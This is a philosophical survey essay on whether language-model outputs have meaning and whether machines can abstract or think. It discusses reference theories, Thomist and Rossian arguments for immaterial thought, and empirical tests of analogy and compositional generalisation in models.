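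Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach a more radical conclusion without relying on a model's lack of contact with things. Their argument is:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. Therefore, what they produce has no literal meaning.

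To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she means the sports bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would say that Sita has said something false, even though her listeners' interpretation would make it true. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant. Pronouns and words like "tall" work similarly. A boy of 130 cm is quite tall if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but short if she is comparing him with people in general.

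Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer the objection that some words are not ambiguous by arguing that marks and sounds have meanings only by convention, and that different conventions can apply to the same mark. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but can be about the back of a car in British English, and they hold that the speaker's intention is needed to determine which variety she is speaking. They don't think speakers can mean whatever they like. A speaker in Toronto, for example, cannot use "boot" for part of a car if she has no reason to expect her audience to understand.

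Small children talk meaningfully without knowing what a convention is, so the attitudes in question can't be very sophisticated. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore allow them to be implicit. A speaker has implicit beliefs about a word's meaning if she has an internal representation that corresponds to the word and models what it contributes to sentences. She has an implicit intention if such a representation explains why she says what she does. This concession is sensible, but it makes the second premise a claim about what happens inside language models, which researchers could investigate.

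Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend that claim mainly by describing how models are built and trained. Tokenizers split text without regard to units of meaning. A transformer would do the same kind of arithmetic if its numbers encoded proteins instead of text. Training rewards predicting tokens, so they conclude that any implicit beliefs a model has are about which tokens go together. In their example, someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, and she remembers which train goes there and tells them. A model answering the same question calculates relations between vectors and picks each token partly at random.

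They also say that "bat" has the same vector whether it means the animal or the equipment. That is true only of the vector the model starts with, before attention adjusts it to the context. Their other points describe how the model works accurately enough, but a system that works this way may or may not contain states that correspond to words and model what those words contribute. Inferring from the training objective alone that such states are absent repeats the redescription fallacy.

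The conclusion is also hard to accept in simple cases. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that there is no fact about what "bat" means in this reply. On their view, readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote it and supply an "ersatz" meaning, as they might if an ant crawling across the sand happened to trace a sentence. This explains how people can learn from a chatbot whose words mean nothing. But the ant's sentence is a coincidence, whereas the chatbot produces the word "bat" because of how people have written about bats.

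### Borrowed reference

Many philosophers think a history of this kind can be enough for a word to refer. Suppose Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so the only thing she believes about Peano is false. Yet she has said something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke explained such cases by a causal chain. Someone gave Peano his name, and it passed from person to person until it reached Lucy.

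Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who devised the original version of this example, argued in 2024 that a language model's words can refer in the same way if the model counts as part of a linguistic community. They describe its training data, in a passage that Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote, as "not just forms, but forms with particular histories of meaningful use". If this is right, the messages in the octopus's cable already referred to coconuts, whether or not the octopus knew what coconuts were.

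This view also has an answer to one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's thought experiments, in which a community's language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts could end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on English, which suggests that models respond only to statistical stand-ins for meaning. A follower of Kripke can agree about the weights and still hold that the two models' words refer to different things. On the causal view, what a name refers to depends on where the name came from, and examining Lucy's brain wouldn't reveal what the names she uses refer to either.

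Kripke did require that someone who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If he heard "Napoleon" and decided to give the name to his pet aardvark, he would not be using it to talk about the emperor. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of this intention, because developers build models to go on using words as they are used in the training texts. Jessica Pepp drops the condition. Millière and Buckner report that she cites involuntary uses of names and the speech of young children as evidence that mechanical repetition can pass reference on.

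*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, an article on Koch's proposal, objects that training doesn't connect a model to these chains at all. It argues that training uses texts only as data about sequences of words, like counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where what the philosophers were saying makes no difference to the count. The article cites ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which is poor evidence. The comparison is also misleading, since a count of "and" discards nearly everything about the books, whereas a trained model connects "Peano" with arithmetic because people wrote about Peano and arithmetic.

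The article's preferred account derives reference from what a model's designers intended. On this account, a thermostat's display can be true because somebody designed the device to report temperatures. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, doubt that the account works for language models. Suppose two teams build the same model, one to estimate how probable sentences are and the other to chat. It would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful text.

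Ambiguity is a more serious problem for the causal view. Millions of people are called Muhammad, and a causal chain that leads back to all of them does not pick out one. When a model tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score, the name can at least be traced to his own file. But a model might also begin a story with "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." The history of these words does not determine who was wearing whose glasses. A human author's intention would, and if the model has none, the sentence may have no single meaning. Some of a model's sentences would then be indeterminate, but it would not follow that all of them are meaningless.

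### Meaning that belongs to the language

Grindrod thinks that much of this debate has started with the wrong kind of intentionality. Philosophers who defend language models have often tried to show that the models' internal states are about something. Mollo and Millière, for instance, think that training on human feedback can give those states content. Grindrod distinguishes this mental intentionality from linguistic intentionality, which is the aboutness of words in use. The convention for using the word "dog" might never have existed without people's intentions, but it doesn't follow that everyone who uses the word afterwards needs an intention to keep the convention going.

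Grindrod develops this with an idea from the philosopher Gareth Evans. Each name belongs to a practice, a body of information that a community associates with the name's bearer. Producers in this practice deal with the bearer directly and can add to or correct the information. Consumers use the name and rely on what producers have contributed. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and nobody thinks this stops them from referring to him. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of every name they use. Their words depend on people who have dealt with the world, much as Bender and Koller insisted, but the words still refer.

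This seems a fair description of what models do with names, though Evans would not have accepted all of it, because he required a speaker to intend to take part in one naming practice and not another. Grindrod leaves that requirement out, so he needs another way to decide which Muhammad a model is talking about. He mentions one suggestion, that later parts of a conversation can settle what an earlier word referred to.

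Grindrod also draws on Ruth Millikan's account of language, which holds that words persist because they are useful to speakers and hearers. A word on a page has its meaning if it descends from earlier uses of that word and if someone or something reproduced it there partly because it is useful. The ant's sentence fails this test. Grindrod thinks a language model's sentences pass it, because training makes the model sensitive to the factors that led people to use each word. He doesn't think this is true of a program that chooses each word based only on the previous one. The difference then depends on how much of a word's use a system has picked up, and it is hard to see where to draw the line. He also admits that words like "that" remain a problem, because the usual alternatives to a speaker's intention, such as pointing and tone of voice, are mostly unavailable to a model.

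### Naming something new

Language models resemble libraries if they borrow all their meaning from human text. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has defended a view of this kind. Lederman and Mahowald call it bibliotechnism and begin by strengthening it. A photocopied page of a biography of Shakespeare has derivative meaning, and it refers to Shakespeare even if the original page fell into a faulty copier by accident. By their definition, only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce words with basic meaning.

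One difficulty is that models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald answer with the example of a program that only swaps names. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false, and perhaps nobody had ever thought it, but it is meaningful because the program took its words from meaningful text and kept the original sentence's structure. They deny that the same string would be a meaningful sentence if a program happened to produce it by drawing words at random. They think models are more like the swapping program, because models write intelligibly as a result of learning from intelligible text and would write gibberish if they had learned from gibberish.

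Names that a model makes up are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who appears to be Robespierre: born in the eighteenth century, involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror and executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Presumably nobody in the training data had ever called him Marion Starlight, so the model can't have copied the name's reference from there.

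Robespierre appeared in the training data under his own name, but Lederman and Mahowald's other case concerns something that didn't appear there at all. Suppose a model draws a harbour out of slashes and dashes, names a crooked mast on the left "Orrin", and writes that Orrin is shorter than the lighthouse. The words "shorter" and "lighthouse" can have inherited their meanings, but if the drawing is new, nobody had written about that mast before. The sentence still seems to be about the mast, and one can check it against the picture. Lederman and Mahowald gave no example of a model doing this, but they expected that models could, since earlier work had shown models naming and altering parts of pictures they had drawn with code. Models that write software now do something similar when they name a function they have just written and refer to it later.

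If models only pass on the meaning of their training text, "Orrin" should refer to nothing. To avoid this result, a bibliotechnist has to find other human attitudes that could give the name its reference. These could be the attitudes of the people who rated answers during post-training, but Lederman and Mahowald suspect that models without that training would do well enough to give us equally good reason to think their names refer. The designers' intentions run into the problem of the two teams. The user's intentions look more promising, but "Orrin" would still seem to refer to the mast if a random text generator had happened to produce the request, since the drawing and the sentences would be the same. Lederman and Mahowald consider the reader's attitudes the best candidate. But a reader can also make sense of letters that the wind has blown into the sand, so the bibliotechnist must explain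 why those are meaningless and the model's words are not.

A better reply may be that a new name can get its reference from old words. If the model writes "the crooked mast on the left, called Orrin", the description picks out the mast using words with inherited meanings, and English already has a convention for introducing names in this way. The name would be new, but its reference would still derive from human language. This does not explain how the model continues to use "Orrin" for that mast, and for nothing else, through a series of further questions. An explanation might well include the claim that the model keeps track of the mast. Pepp makes a similar suggestion, that novel reference might rest on a simple capacity to have a particular object in mind, without full beliefs or intentions.

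Lederman and Mahowald draw a bolder conclusion from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if ascribing them explains its behaviour well. The explanation has to be simpler than its rivals and accurate across many possible circumstances. "The apple wants to reach the ground" fails because gravity is just as simple and predicts more. "The model intends 'Orrin' to stand for the mast" does better because it predicts how the model would answer many questions about the drawing, and those predictions would be hard to get from the weights. They conclude that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should treat novel reference as some evidence that models have intentions.

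The conditional is reasonable, but their only evidence for it was a single answer from GPT-4. They left it to later work to establish how reliably models can do this. Reliability matters a great deal because, on their own account, an ascription has to hold up in a wide range of cases.

### From meaningful words to a mind

A photocopier produces meaningful pages but has no mind. Showing that a model's words refer, whether through causal chains or because they belong to an existing naming practice, therefore does not establish whether the model thinks. According to Millière and Buckner, Emma Borg holds that a model's words have content through deference to a linguistic community, although the model has no original intentionality. Lederman and Mahowald leave open whether models understand what they write.

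Meaningless output would not show that a model has no mind. Lederman and Mahowald hold that rabbits have beliefs and desires, though rabbits produce no sentences. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's words are meaningless because it lacks intentions, so citing that meaninglessness as evidence that it lacks intentions would be circular.

Basic meaning is different because, by definition, it comes only from something with beliefs, desires and intentions. To show that "Orrin" had basic meaning, one would have to show that the model had these. Nobody could tell this from the sentence about the lighthouse, because a person, a copier or a random shuffle of words could have produced it. One would have to show that the model wrote the sentence because it intended to say something about the mast. An interpretationist would accept that it did if attributing this intention to the model explained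 and predicted its behavior better than any alternative. Searle would reply that the attribution could explain and predict the behavior perfectly even if the model meant nothing.

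## The argument that only an immaterial intellect can abstract

Many philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle do not see aboutness as the main obstacle to machine thought. A dog's desire for its dinner is directed at the dinner, and a match is directed by its chemistry at producing a flame. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, regards both as entirely material. He thinks no material thing can have a concept, because a concept is universal and has exactly one content. If he is right, a machine could have states that are about things, as a dog does, and still be unable to think.

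### From the senses to the concept

The classic account of how people form concepts is in Aquinas's thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*. Aquinas began with the senses, each of which works through a bodily organ. He held that matter makes a thing this individual rather than another of the same kind, and therefore that a power working through an organ can know only particulars. A person sees one horse or another, not horses in general. Perception also supplies mental images, which a person can recall when the horse is gone, but an image still represents an individual, since anyone who pictures a horse gives it some height and colour.

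Aquinas then distinguished two powers of the intellect, an active one called the agent intellect and a receptive one called the possible intellect. Colours can act on the eye because both are bodily. Images are bodily likenesses of individuals, so they cannot act on the possible intellect by themselves. The agent intellect "illuminates" them and draws out what belongs to the nature of the thing, leaving aside whatever belongs only to the individual. The possible intellect ends up with a likeness of the nature alone. Nothing moves from the image into the intellect the way a body moves from one place to another.

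When someone forms the concept of a human being, the intellect leaves out any particular person's flesh and bones but keeps flesh and bones in general, since having them is part of being human. Mathematicians leave out more, because they can consider a shape without considering whether anything is hot or cold. Aquinas rejected the objection that thinking of a thing otherwise than as it is must be an error. He replied that it would be false to say that an apple's colour exists apart from the apple, but not false to think about the colour and ignore the apple. He thought Plato had wrongly supposed that whatever the intellect can consider separately also exists separately. Aquinas also held that the intellect cannot think without turning back to images, so he expected damage to bodily organs to disrupt thought.

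His reason for calling the intellect immaterial comes to this:

1. Whatever matter receives, it receives as a particular.
2. The intellect receives the natures of things as universals.
3. Therefore, the intellect does not receive them in matter.

Wax that takes the shape of a seal, for example, is one more thing with that shape. Feser applies the point to the brain. If people's neural activity traced out a circle whenever they thought about circles, that pattern would have its own size and flaws, like a drawn circle, whereas the concept applies to every possible circle. Images also lack the precision of concepts. Nobody can picture 5,000,000 trees differently from 4,999,999, but anyone who can count understands the difference.

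### Whether a thought shares the features of its object

The word "circle" printed in a book is a particular patch of ink, yet it applies to every circle, so a particular material thing can represent something universal. Feser would answer that ink does so only because people have a convention for using it, and that a symbol in the brain would likewise depend on something else for its meaning. This answer replaces the premise that matter is particular with the claim that nothing material can represent a universal in its own right, which his opponents deny. Cameron Buckner, for example, holds that neural networks abstract general categories from examples. Feser argues against the view that a symbol gets its content from what causes it, because the same figures would cause the symbol whether it meant "triangle" or "three-sided figure".

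According to Pasnau's *Abstract Truth in Thomas Aquinas*, Aquinas treated abstractness as a way of representing things, not a way of existing. On this reading, the forms in the intellect have abstract content but exist concretely, as forms in particular minds. In an earlier paper (1998), Pasnau accused Aquinas of a "content fallacy", or confusing facts about what we think with facts about the thinking itself. A crude example is inferring that Bob's thought is red because he is thinking about a red sports car. Pasnau thinks Aquinas inferred that the intellect is immaterial from the premise that it is concerned with universals. If Pasnau is right, step 2 above is true only of what the intellect represents, but step 3 requires it to be true of the state that does the representing.

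Feser replies that the argument is valid on a more charitable reading. On that reading, the objects of thought have a feature that only immaterial things can have, and thought has the same feature, so thought is immaterial too. For Aquinas, the feature is universality. The universal circle applies to every circle, and so does a geometer's thought about circles.

The argument is valid if "applies to" means the same thing both times, which is doubtful. A geometer's thought applies to all circles because it is about them, but a printed definition of a circle is also about all circles. On Pasnau's reading, Aquinas took the forms in the intellect to be immaterial. But if a concrete state of one person's mind can represent something universal, anyone who denies that a concrete state of her brain could do so needs a further reason.

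### Chatbots and the grasp of universals

Many of Aquinas's modern followers treat predication as the clearest sign that someone grasps universals. To say that a book is blue is to attribute a general quality to a particular thing. Chatbots constantly produce sentences of this kind, and Lazzari, who writes in this tradition, sets out an argument that one could build on them:

1. Anything that predicates in grammatical language knows universals.
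2. Anything that knows universals has an immaterial power of knowing.
3. Chatbots predicate in grammatical language.
4. Therefore, chatbots have an immaterial power of knowing.

Lazzari rejects premises 1 and 3. He argues that command of grammar is not enough, because Aquinas's argument depends on an intellect's drawing universals from things outside itself. Following Bender and Koller, he holds that chatbots only produce probable strings of text and never attribute a quality to anything. He also considers whether training might give a model concepts in the way Aquinas believed God gives them to angels, directly and without senses. He thinks the cases are too different, since training calculates how parts of the data go together and never involves grasping a whole.

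The comparison does show that Aquinas did not think every intellect needs senses. He also did not think that senses are enough, since he denied that dogs have concepts even though they can see and smell. So Lazzari's point explains why a chatbot that learned only from text would have no images to abstract from, but giving it a camera would not satisfy Aquinas, because it would still lack an agent intellect. Gyula Klima reaches this conclusion more directly, arguing that computers process information in a material medium, so any universality in their output must derive from human concepts. His argument depends on Aquinas's view of what matter can receive, and anyone who accepts Pasnau's charge will reject it.

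### Plus and quus

James Ross, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, looked for an argument whose premises contemporary philosophers would already accept. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, relied mainly on the claim that thought is determinate. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, gives the basic idea as a syllogism:

1. Formal thinking is always determinate.
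2. No physical process is ever determinate.
3. Therefore, formal thinking is not a physical process.

Formal thinking, such as adding, squaring or reasoning by *modus ponens*, is determinate if it has one definite form and excludes every incompatible one. Ross says that someone who adds 11 and 11 is doing something that would have given 44 if the numbers had been 22 and 22. She may make mistakes, and some sums are too long for her to finish, but what she is doing must settle the right answer for every pair of numbers. Otherwise she is estimating or following some other routine. Similarly, *modus ponens* is valid because no argument of that form leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Reasoning that only came close to the form would not guarantee this.

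For premise 2, Ross adapted a puzzle from Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57, and a friend asks her for 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

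| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 and 1 | 58 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

If she has always meant quus, she should now answer 5. Her past answers can't refute the sceptic. Even if she had worked out every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 56, all 3,249 answers would fit both addition and quus. More practice wouldn't help, because the sceptic could replace 57 in the definition with a number larger than any she had added. There are infinitely many such numbers, so infinitely many rules fit any finite record.

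Ross argued that an adding machine is in the same position. If it displays 5 for 68 + 57, it may be a broken adder or a working quadder. As Kripke pointed out, what counts as a breakdown depends on which program the machine is running, which is the point at issue. Longer observation would not settle the question, because the machine could be computing a function like one Ross described, which matches addition for $10^{40}$ years and then gives answers that are too high by one. Ross supposed the universe would have ended by then.

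Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which function the machine computes. Ross went further and concluded that the machine does not add at all, because a process counts as adding only if there is a fact that it computes addition rather than some rival function. "The machine adds the way puppets walk," he wrote. By his argument, the same would hold for any neural network. Researchers have analysed a small network that learned modular addition to find out what procedure it uses, but Ross maintained that physical processes remain indeterminate however minutely we describe their "innermost mechanisms". He claimed only that thinking is not *wholly* physical, and allowed that it may need a physical medium.

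Pasnau's objection is weaker against Ross than against Aquinas. Someone can reason by *modus ponens* without thinking about *modus ponens*, so the form belongs to her reasoning and not just to its subject matter. Ross's critics have mostly denied one of his premises rather than raise this objection.

### Is every physical process indeterminate?

In *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism*, Dillard (2011) concluded that Ross had not shown that thinking is immaterial. Feser reports and answers several of Dillard's objections, most of them against premise 2. One is that Kripke's puzzle might show only that our *evidence* doesn't settle which function a process has. Feser replies that Kripke made a stronger claim, that even an omniscient God would find nothing to settle it.

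Dillard also observed that the logic gates in a computer differ from one another in determinate ways, as an "and" gate differs from an "or" gate. Feser answers that we cannot tell from physics alone whether a circuit is an "and" gate or a faulty specimen of something else, because that depends on what its designer intended. He is right that whether a circuit is faulty depends on the designer's intentions. But whether it now gives a high voltage only when both inputs are high is an ordinary physical fact. That fact rules out many functions but not all, since relabelling the voltages still turns "and" into "or", as Shagrir pointed out, so the circuit does not meet Ross's requirement that a process rule out every rival function.

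Dispositions offer a more direct way to deny premise 2. Chalmers's reply to Putnam, that a program also specifies what a machine would do in circumstances that never arise, applies here. Suppose nobody has used a certain calculator for numbers above 56. To compute quus, it would need some part that compared each number with 57 and overrode the sum. If it has no such part and carries digits in the usual way, it would display 125 if someone entered 68 + 57, and that is already true of it. This rules out Kripke's original quus as the function that calculator computes.

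Ross can choose a function that differs from addition only for inputs the calculator cannot handle. A calculator with eight digits cannot display 99,999,999 + 1. One may say that it adds but has too few digits to show the result, while a sceptic can say that it computes a function that stops there. Describing the stopping point as a limitation seems to presuppose what the machine was meant to do. Yet Ross makes this allowance for people. He admits that he can't complete most cases of *modus ponens*, because the premises are too long to remember, and he calls such limits "adventitious". A naturalist can reasonably ask for the same allowance for the calculator. Ross would refuse on the ground that a person's thinking has a definite form to begin with, but this reply relies on premise 1.

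Other naturalists deny premise 2 by counting a system's history among the physical facts. They appeal to function, meaning what a mechanism was selected or designed to do. Feser objects with an example from Hilary Putnam. Suppose some structure evolved in dogs' brains because it helped them get meat. A dog would be just as satisfied by vegetable protein that looked, smelled and tasted exactly like meat, so the history doesn't determine whether the structure means "meat" or "edible stuff with this smell and taste". The same problem arises for a network that learned to add from examples. A rule that differed from addition only on sums outside the examples would have had the same training loss. Selection can therefore explain why a system gets its answers right without determining what would make a new answer right.

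A naturalist might then say that a machine computes the simplest function that fits its workings, which is addition. The usual objection comes from Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" to mean green before a certain time and blue afterwards. "Green" seems simpler than "grue" to people who already have the word "green". Someone brought up on "quus" could define "plus" as quus with an exception for numbers from 57 upwards, and might think addition is the stranger function. So the naturalist's reply works only if addition is simpler whatever vocabulary one starts with. There is some reason to think this is true for machines, because an ordinary adding circuit needs an extra part to compute quus.

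Brian Leftow suggested that the brain and its surroundings together might determine the content of a thought. Feser objects that if nothing in a calculator determines whether it is adding or malfunctioning, he sees no reason why considering the rest of the universe should help. This is a fair reply to a theory that merely adds more physical facts, but it assumes that dispositions do not settle what the calculator is doing.

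Dillard's most interesting objection uses the Aristotelian view of nature against Ross. If a match has a power to produce flame and heat in particular, then at least one physical process seems to be determinate. Feser answers that powers in nature only approximate the pure functions we use to describe them. Ross accepted that benzene rings and carbon crystals are definite structures, but said they are not pure functions, because any description of them must mention the kind of matter they are made of. A naturalist could accept this and say that an adding circuit is likewise a definite structure made of a certain kind of matter. She would then have to explain why having such a structure is enough for adding, even though the structure is not a pure function.

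### Is human thought any more determinate?

Kripke's puzzle was originally about people. If the woman insists that she always meant plus and not quus, the sceptic asks what she meant by "plus" when she said that to herself. Mental images don't help her, since any image also fits many rules. This doesn't trouble Feser, because Aristotelians regard images as bodily and expect them to be indeterminate. But the sceptic's question applies to whatever passes through her mind, and if nothing there determines what she meant, premise 1 is false.

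Dillard suggested that Ross's critics could deny premise 1 by adopting the "sceptical solution" that Kripke found in Wittgenstein. On this view, no fact about the woman makes it true that she means addition, but we may say that she does as long as her community accepts her use of "plus" as adding. Feser borrows a reply from Searle, who asked how anyone could know that by "agreement" with the community she meant agreement and not "quagreement".

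Ross's more general answer was that a critic who denies that people ever really add must know what adding is, and so must have the kind of definite thought she says nobody has. Feser argues further that if people only approximate valid reasoning, then no argument is really valid, including the critic's own. The natural sciences, which she usually appeals to, would also lose the mathematics and logic they rely on.

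This shows that a critic must understand "add" as well as other people do, but it's less clear that ordinary understanding excludes every conceivable rival to addition. Someone can deny that any exact number of grains makes a heap without having a precise concept of a heap, because her denial is true however one makes the word precise. A critic of Ross could similarly hold that her denial is true on every acceptable interpretation of "adding". Wein (2013), in *Purity of form and function*, goes further and sees no good reason to accept that logical thinking needs "pure forms". An accountant's sums can come out right whether or not her thinking excludes a function that diverges from addition in $10^{40}$ years. Ross would object that validity has to cover every possible case, so Wein's view requires an account of validity on which a logician can define a valid form exactly even though nobody's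 thinking matches it perfectly.

Even if Ross is right that human thought is determinate, one can still ask how being immaterial would make it so. An immaterial spirit that had only ever added small numbers would face the sceptic's question too. Kripke considered the answer that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state that nothing else explains, and called it "desperate" and "mysterious". Feser accepts this answer and defends it with an older distinction between words and concepts. In Feser's view, a word needs interpreting because it has features apart from its meaning, such as its shape or the chemistry of its ink, whereas a concept has no nature beyond being about its object. He argues that if every sign needed other signs to interpret it, interpretation would never end, so some signs must simply be their meanings.

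Interpretation has to stop somewhere, but it might stop in what people do, as Wittgenstein thought, rather than in a special kind of sign. And if meaning can be basic, a materialist may ask why it couldn't be a basic feature of some brain states. Feser answers that a brain state always has other features, which fit more than one meaning. That implies we can't read the meaning off those features, but it doesn't show that the state can't also have a determinate meaning.

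The exchange continued in Dillard's *Ross revisited* (2014), to which Feser replied in 2017.

### Mimicry and stage magic

In his answer to Chen and colleagues, Feser defines intelligence as the connected capacities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and infer one proposition from another. Skill in mathematics, language or science normally follows from these capacities, though immaturity or brain damage can prevent it. He therefore objects to defining intelligence by a list of tasks. He compares this to defining gold as a yellowish metal, which would not distinguish it from pyrite.

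Menuge (2025), in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, applies a similar standard to a model that has learned *modus ponens*. If its training texts had consistently argued "if P then Q; Q; therefore P", the same training would have taught it that fallacy. Menuge infers that the model is right only by accident. He says that a student who has followed a proof that *modus ponens* never leads from true premises to a false conclusion will keep to the rule through months of bad arguments, while a model retrained on such arguments would soon stop following it.

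The difference in stability, if real, would be a good reason to think the model doesn't understand why the rule works. The point about accident is weaker, because a student with a bad enough teacher could also learn the fallacy. Menuge also argues that a computer cannot access logical relations, since these exist outside space and time and cannot interact with physical objects. But if they cannot interact with anything, it is hard to see how an immaterial soul could access them either. Aquinas avoided this problem by starting from material things.

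Feser makes his own case against machines by comparing AI to stage magic. Penn and Teller use sleight of hand and other ordinary methods. Even if magic were real, they would not be performing it, because such methods can only produce an illusion, and improving them would only produce a better illusion. Feser thinks the same is true of AI, because its algorithms respond to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meanings, so they can only imitate intelligence. He presents this as a simple conceptual point about the methods.

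The comparison is convincing about magic because everyone agrees that magic, if it existed, would not work by ordinary physical means, but people disagree about whether intelligence does. Feser adds that computer architectures are designed only to mimic, but a designer's aims don't settle what a device can do. A clock copied for decoration might still keep time. Neurons, like Lerchner's logic gates, respond to voltages and not to meanings. Feser can accept this because he holds that the brain is not sufficient for thought. A materialist who thinks it is sufficient has no reason to accept that methods of this type can only imitate intelligence, unless Aquinas's or Ross's argument has already persuaded her that they cannot produce it.

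## The argument that models match patterns and do not abstract

Feser and Ross would deny that a machine had concepts even if it passed every test. Many computer scientists and psychologists doubt that language models abstract, because the models keep failing tests that abstraction should make easy. On their view, a model matches a problem to patterns in its training text and fails when the problem departs from those patterns. Nothing about matter or symbols makes these failures inevitable, so a better model could prove them wrong.

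In 2019 the computer scientist François Chollet gave the position a theory by defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, meaning how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience, allowing for what it already knew. With enough examples, a developer can train a system to do well at almost any single task, so skill at that task is weak evidence of intelligence. Mitchell sets a similar standard for having a concept, which is that the learner can pick it up from a few cases and apply it to situations that look quite different. For example, a child who has learned what "next" means in a bus queue can apply it to letters, stairs or kings.

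In statistical terms, the argument is that models interpolate well but extrapolate badly. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* describes an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues trained a model from scratch on simple operations, such as shifting every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that A becomes N, or moving the last letter of a word to the front, so that APPLE becomes EAPPL. The model failed on words of three or five letters when it had trained only on four-letter words, and it also failed when tested on a different rule from the one it had learned.

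A model trained only on letter puzzles is a poor guide to one trained on trillions of words. It is hard even to say which cases require the larger model to extrapolate, because outsiders rarely know what its training text contained, and a new case can be close to the old ones in one respect and distant in another. A five-letter word, for example, differs in length from a four-letter one, but most people would think the two very similar.

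### Recombining familiar parts

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks have the wrong structure to explain thought. Anyone who can understand "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this feature systematicity, and proposed that it arises because thoughts have parts that a thinker can rearrange according to rules. A symbolic program can do this easily, because it has a separate symbol for Jerry and can move it from one position to another. A neural network spreads its representation of Jerry over many units and has no built-in way to move it. In Millière and Buckner's summary of the resulting dilemma, networks either fail to be systematic or succeed only by implementing a symbolic system.

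Only the first possibility counts against the claim that a machine can think. If a network implemented a symbolic system, it would have the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn believed thought requires, and their complaint would be that neural networks add nothing to the theory of the mind.

Researchers test whether networks are systematic by restricting the training data. They might include "hedgehog" only as the subject of sentences and then test the network on sentences where the word is the object. They might also train on phrases like "the cat on the mat in the hall" and test on phrases with many more nested parts. The ability to handle such cases is called compositional generalisation. Standard transformers get nearly everything right when the test puts a known word into a familiar structure. In 2022, Yao and Koller found that transformers failed almost completely when the structure was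 new. Two years later, Wu, Qiu and colleagues traced some of these failures to accidental features of the notation the tests used for sentence meanings. Transformers did much better after the researchers changed the notation and kept the meanings the same.

Lake and Baroni's network, which matched human accuracy on tasks of this kind, had to work out the rules of many small artificial languages from a few examples each. If "dax" meant "jump" and "fep" meant "do it three times", the network had to respond to "dax fep" with three jumps. It made many of the same mistakes as people. It also had trouble with extra repetitions, and critics found that its performance depended on how the arbitrary labels were matched to meanings, which should make no difference to anyone following a rule.

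Lake and Baroni's defenders can say that people are not perfectly systematic either, and that a model of human thought should copy human errors. That is reasonable for the error rate. But a person who has learned a word for "three times" has no trouble with a word for "seven times", even if she sometimes loses count. Her mistakes look like lapses in applying a general rule, and the network's failure suggests that it has no such rule.

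### The alphabet in the wrong order

Language models are trained on too much text for anyone to control what it contains, so researchers test the models by changing familiar problems. Much of this work uses letter-string puzzles, which Douglas Hofstadter introduced because they require little knowledge. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, most people say that i j k l should change to i j k m. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of puzzle, and the psychologists concluded that it had developed an ability to reason by analogy.

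The internet contains the alphabet in its usual order a great many times. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore made up an alphabet and told GPT-3 to use that instead. The same puzzle looks like this in the ordinary alphabet and in a shuffled one:

| Alphabet | Example | Puzzle | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a b c d e f g h i j k l m … | a b c d → a b c e | i j k l → ? | i j k m |
| x y l k w b f z t n j r q … | x y l k → x y l w | t n j r → ? | t n j q |

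In both rows, the solver replaces the last letter with the one after it. In the shuffled alphabet, w comes after k and q comes after r. Someone who mistakenly used the ordinary alphabet would answer t n j s.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 263 people and three GPT models on analogy puzzles that used alphabets with between two and twenty letters out of place, or "alphabets" of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people were right 75% of the time, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well whatever the alphabet, while the models did much worse as it became stranger. People's advantage shrank on harder puzzles, such as those that also reversed the string and inserted irrelevant letters. With three such complications, people were right 26% of the time and GPT-4 about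 20%.

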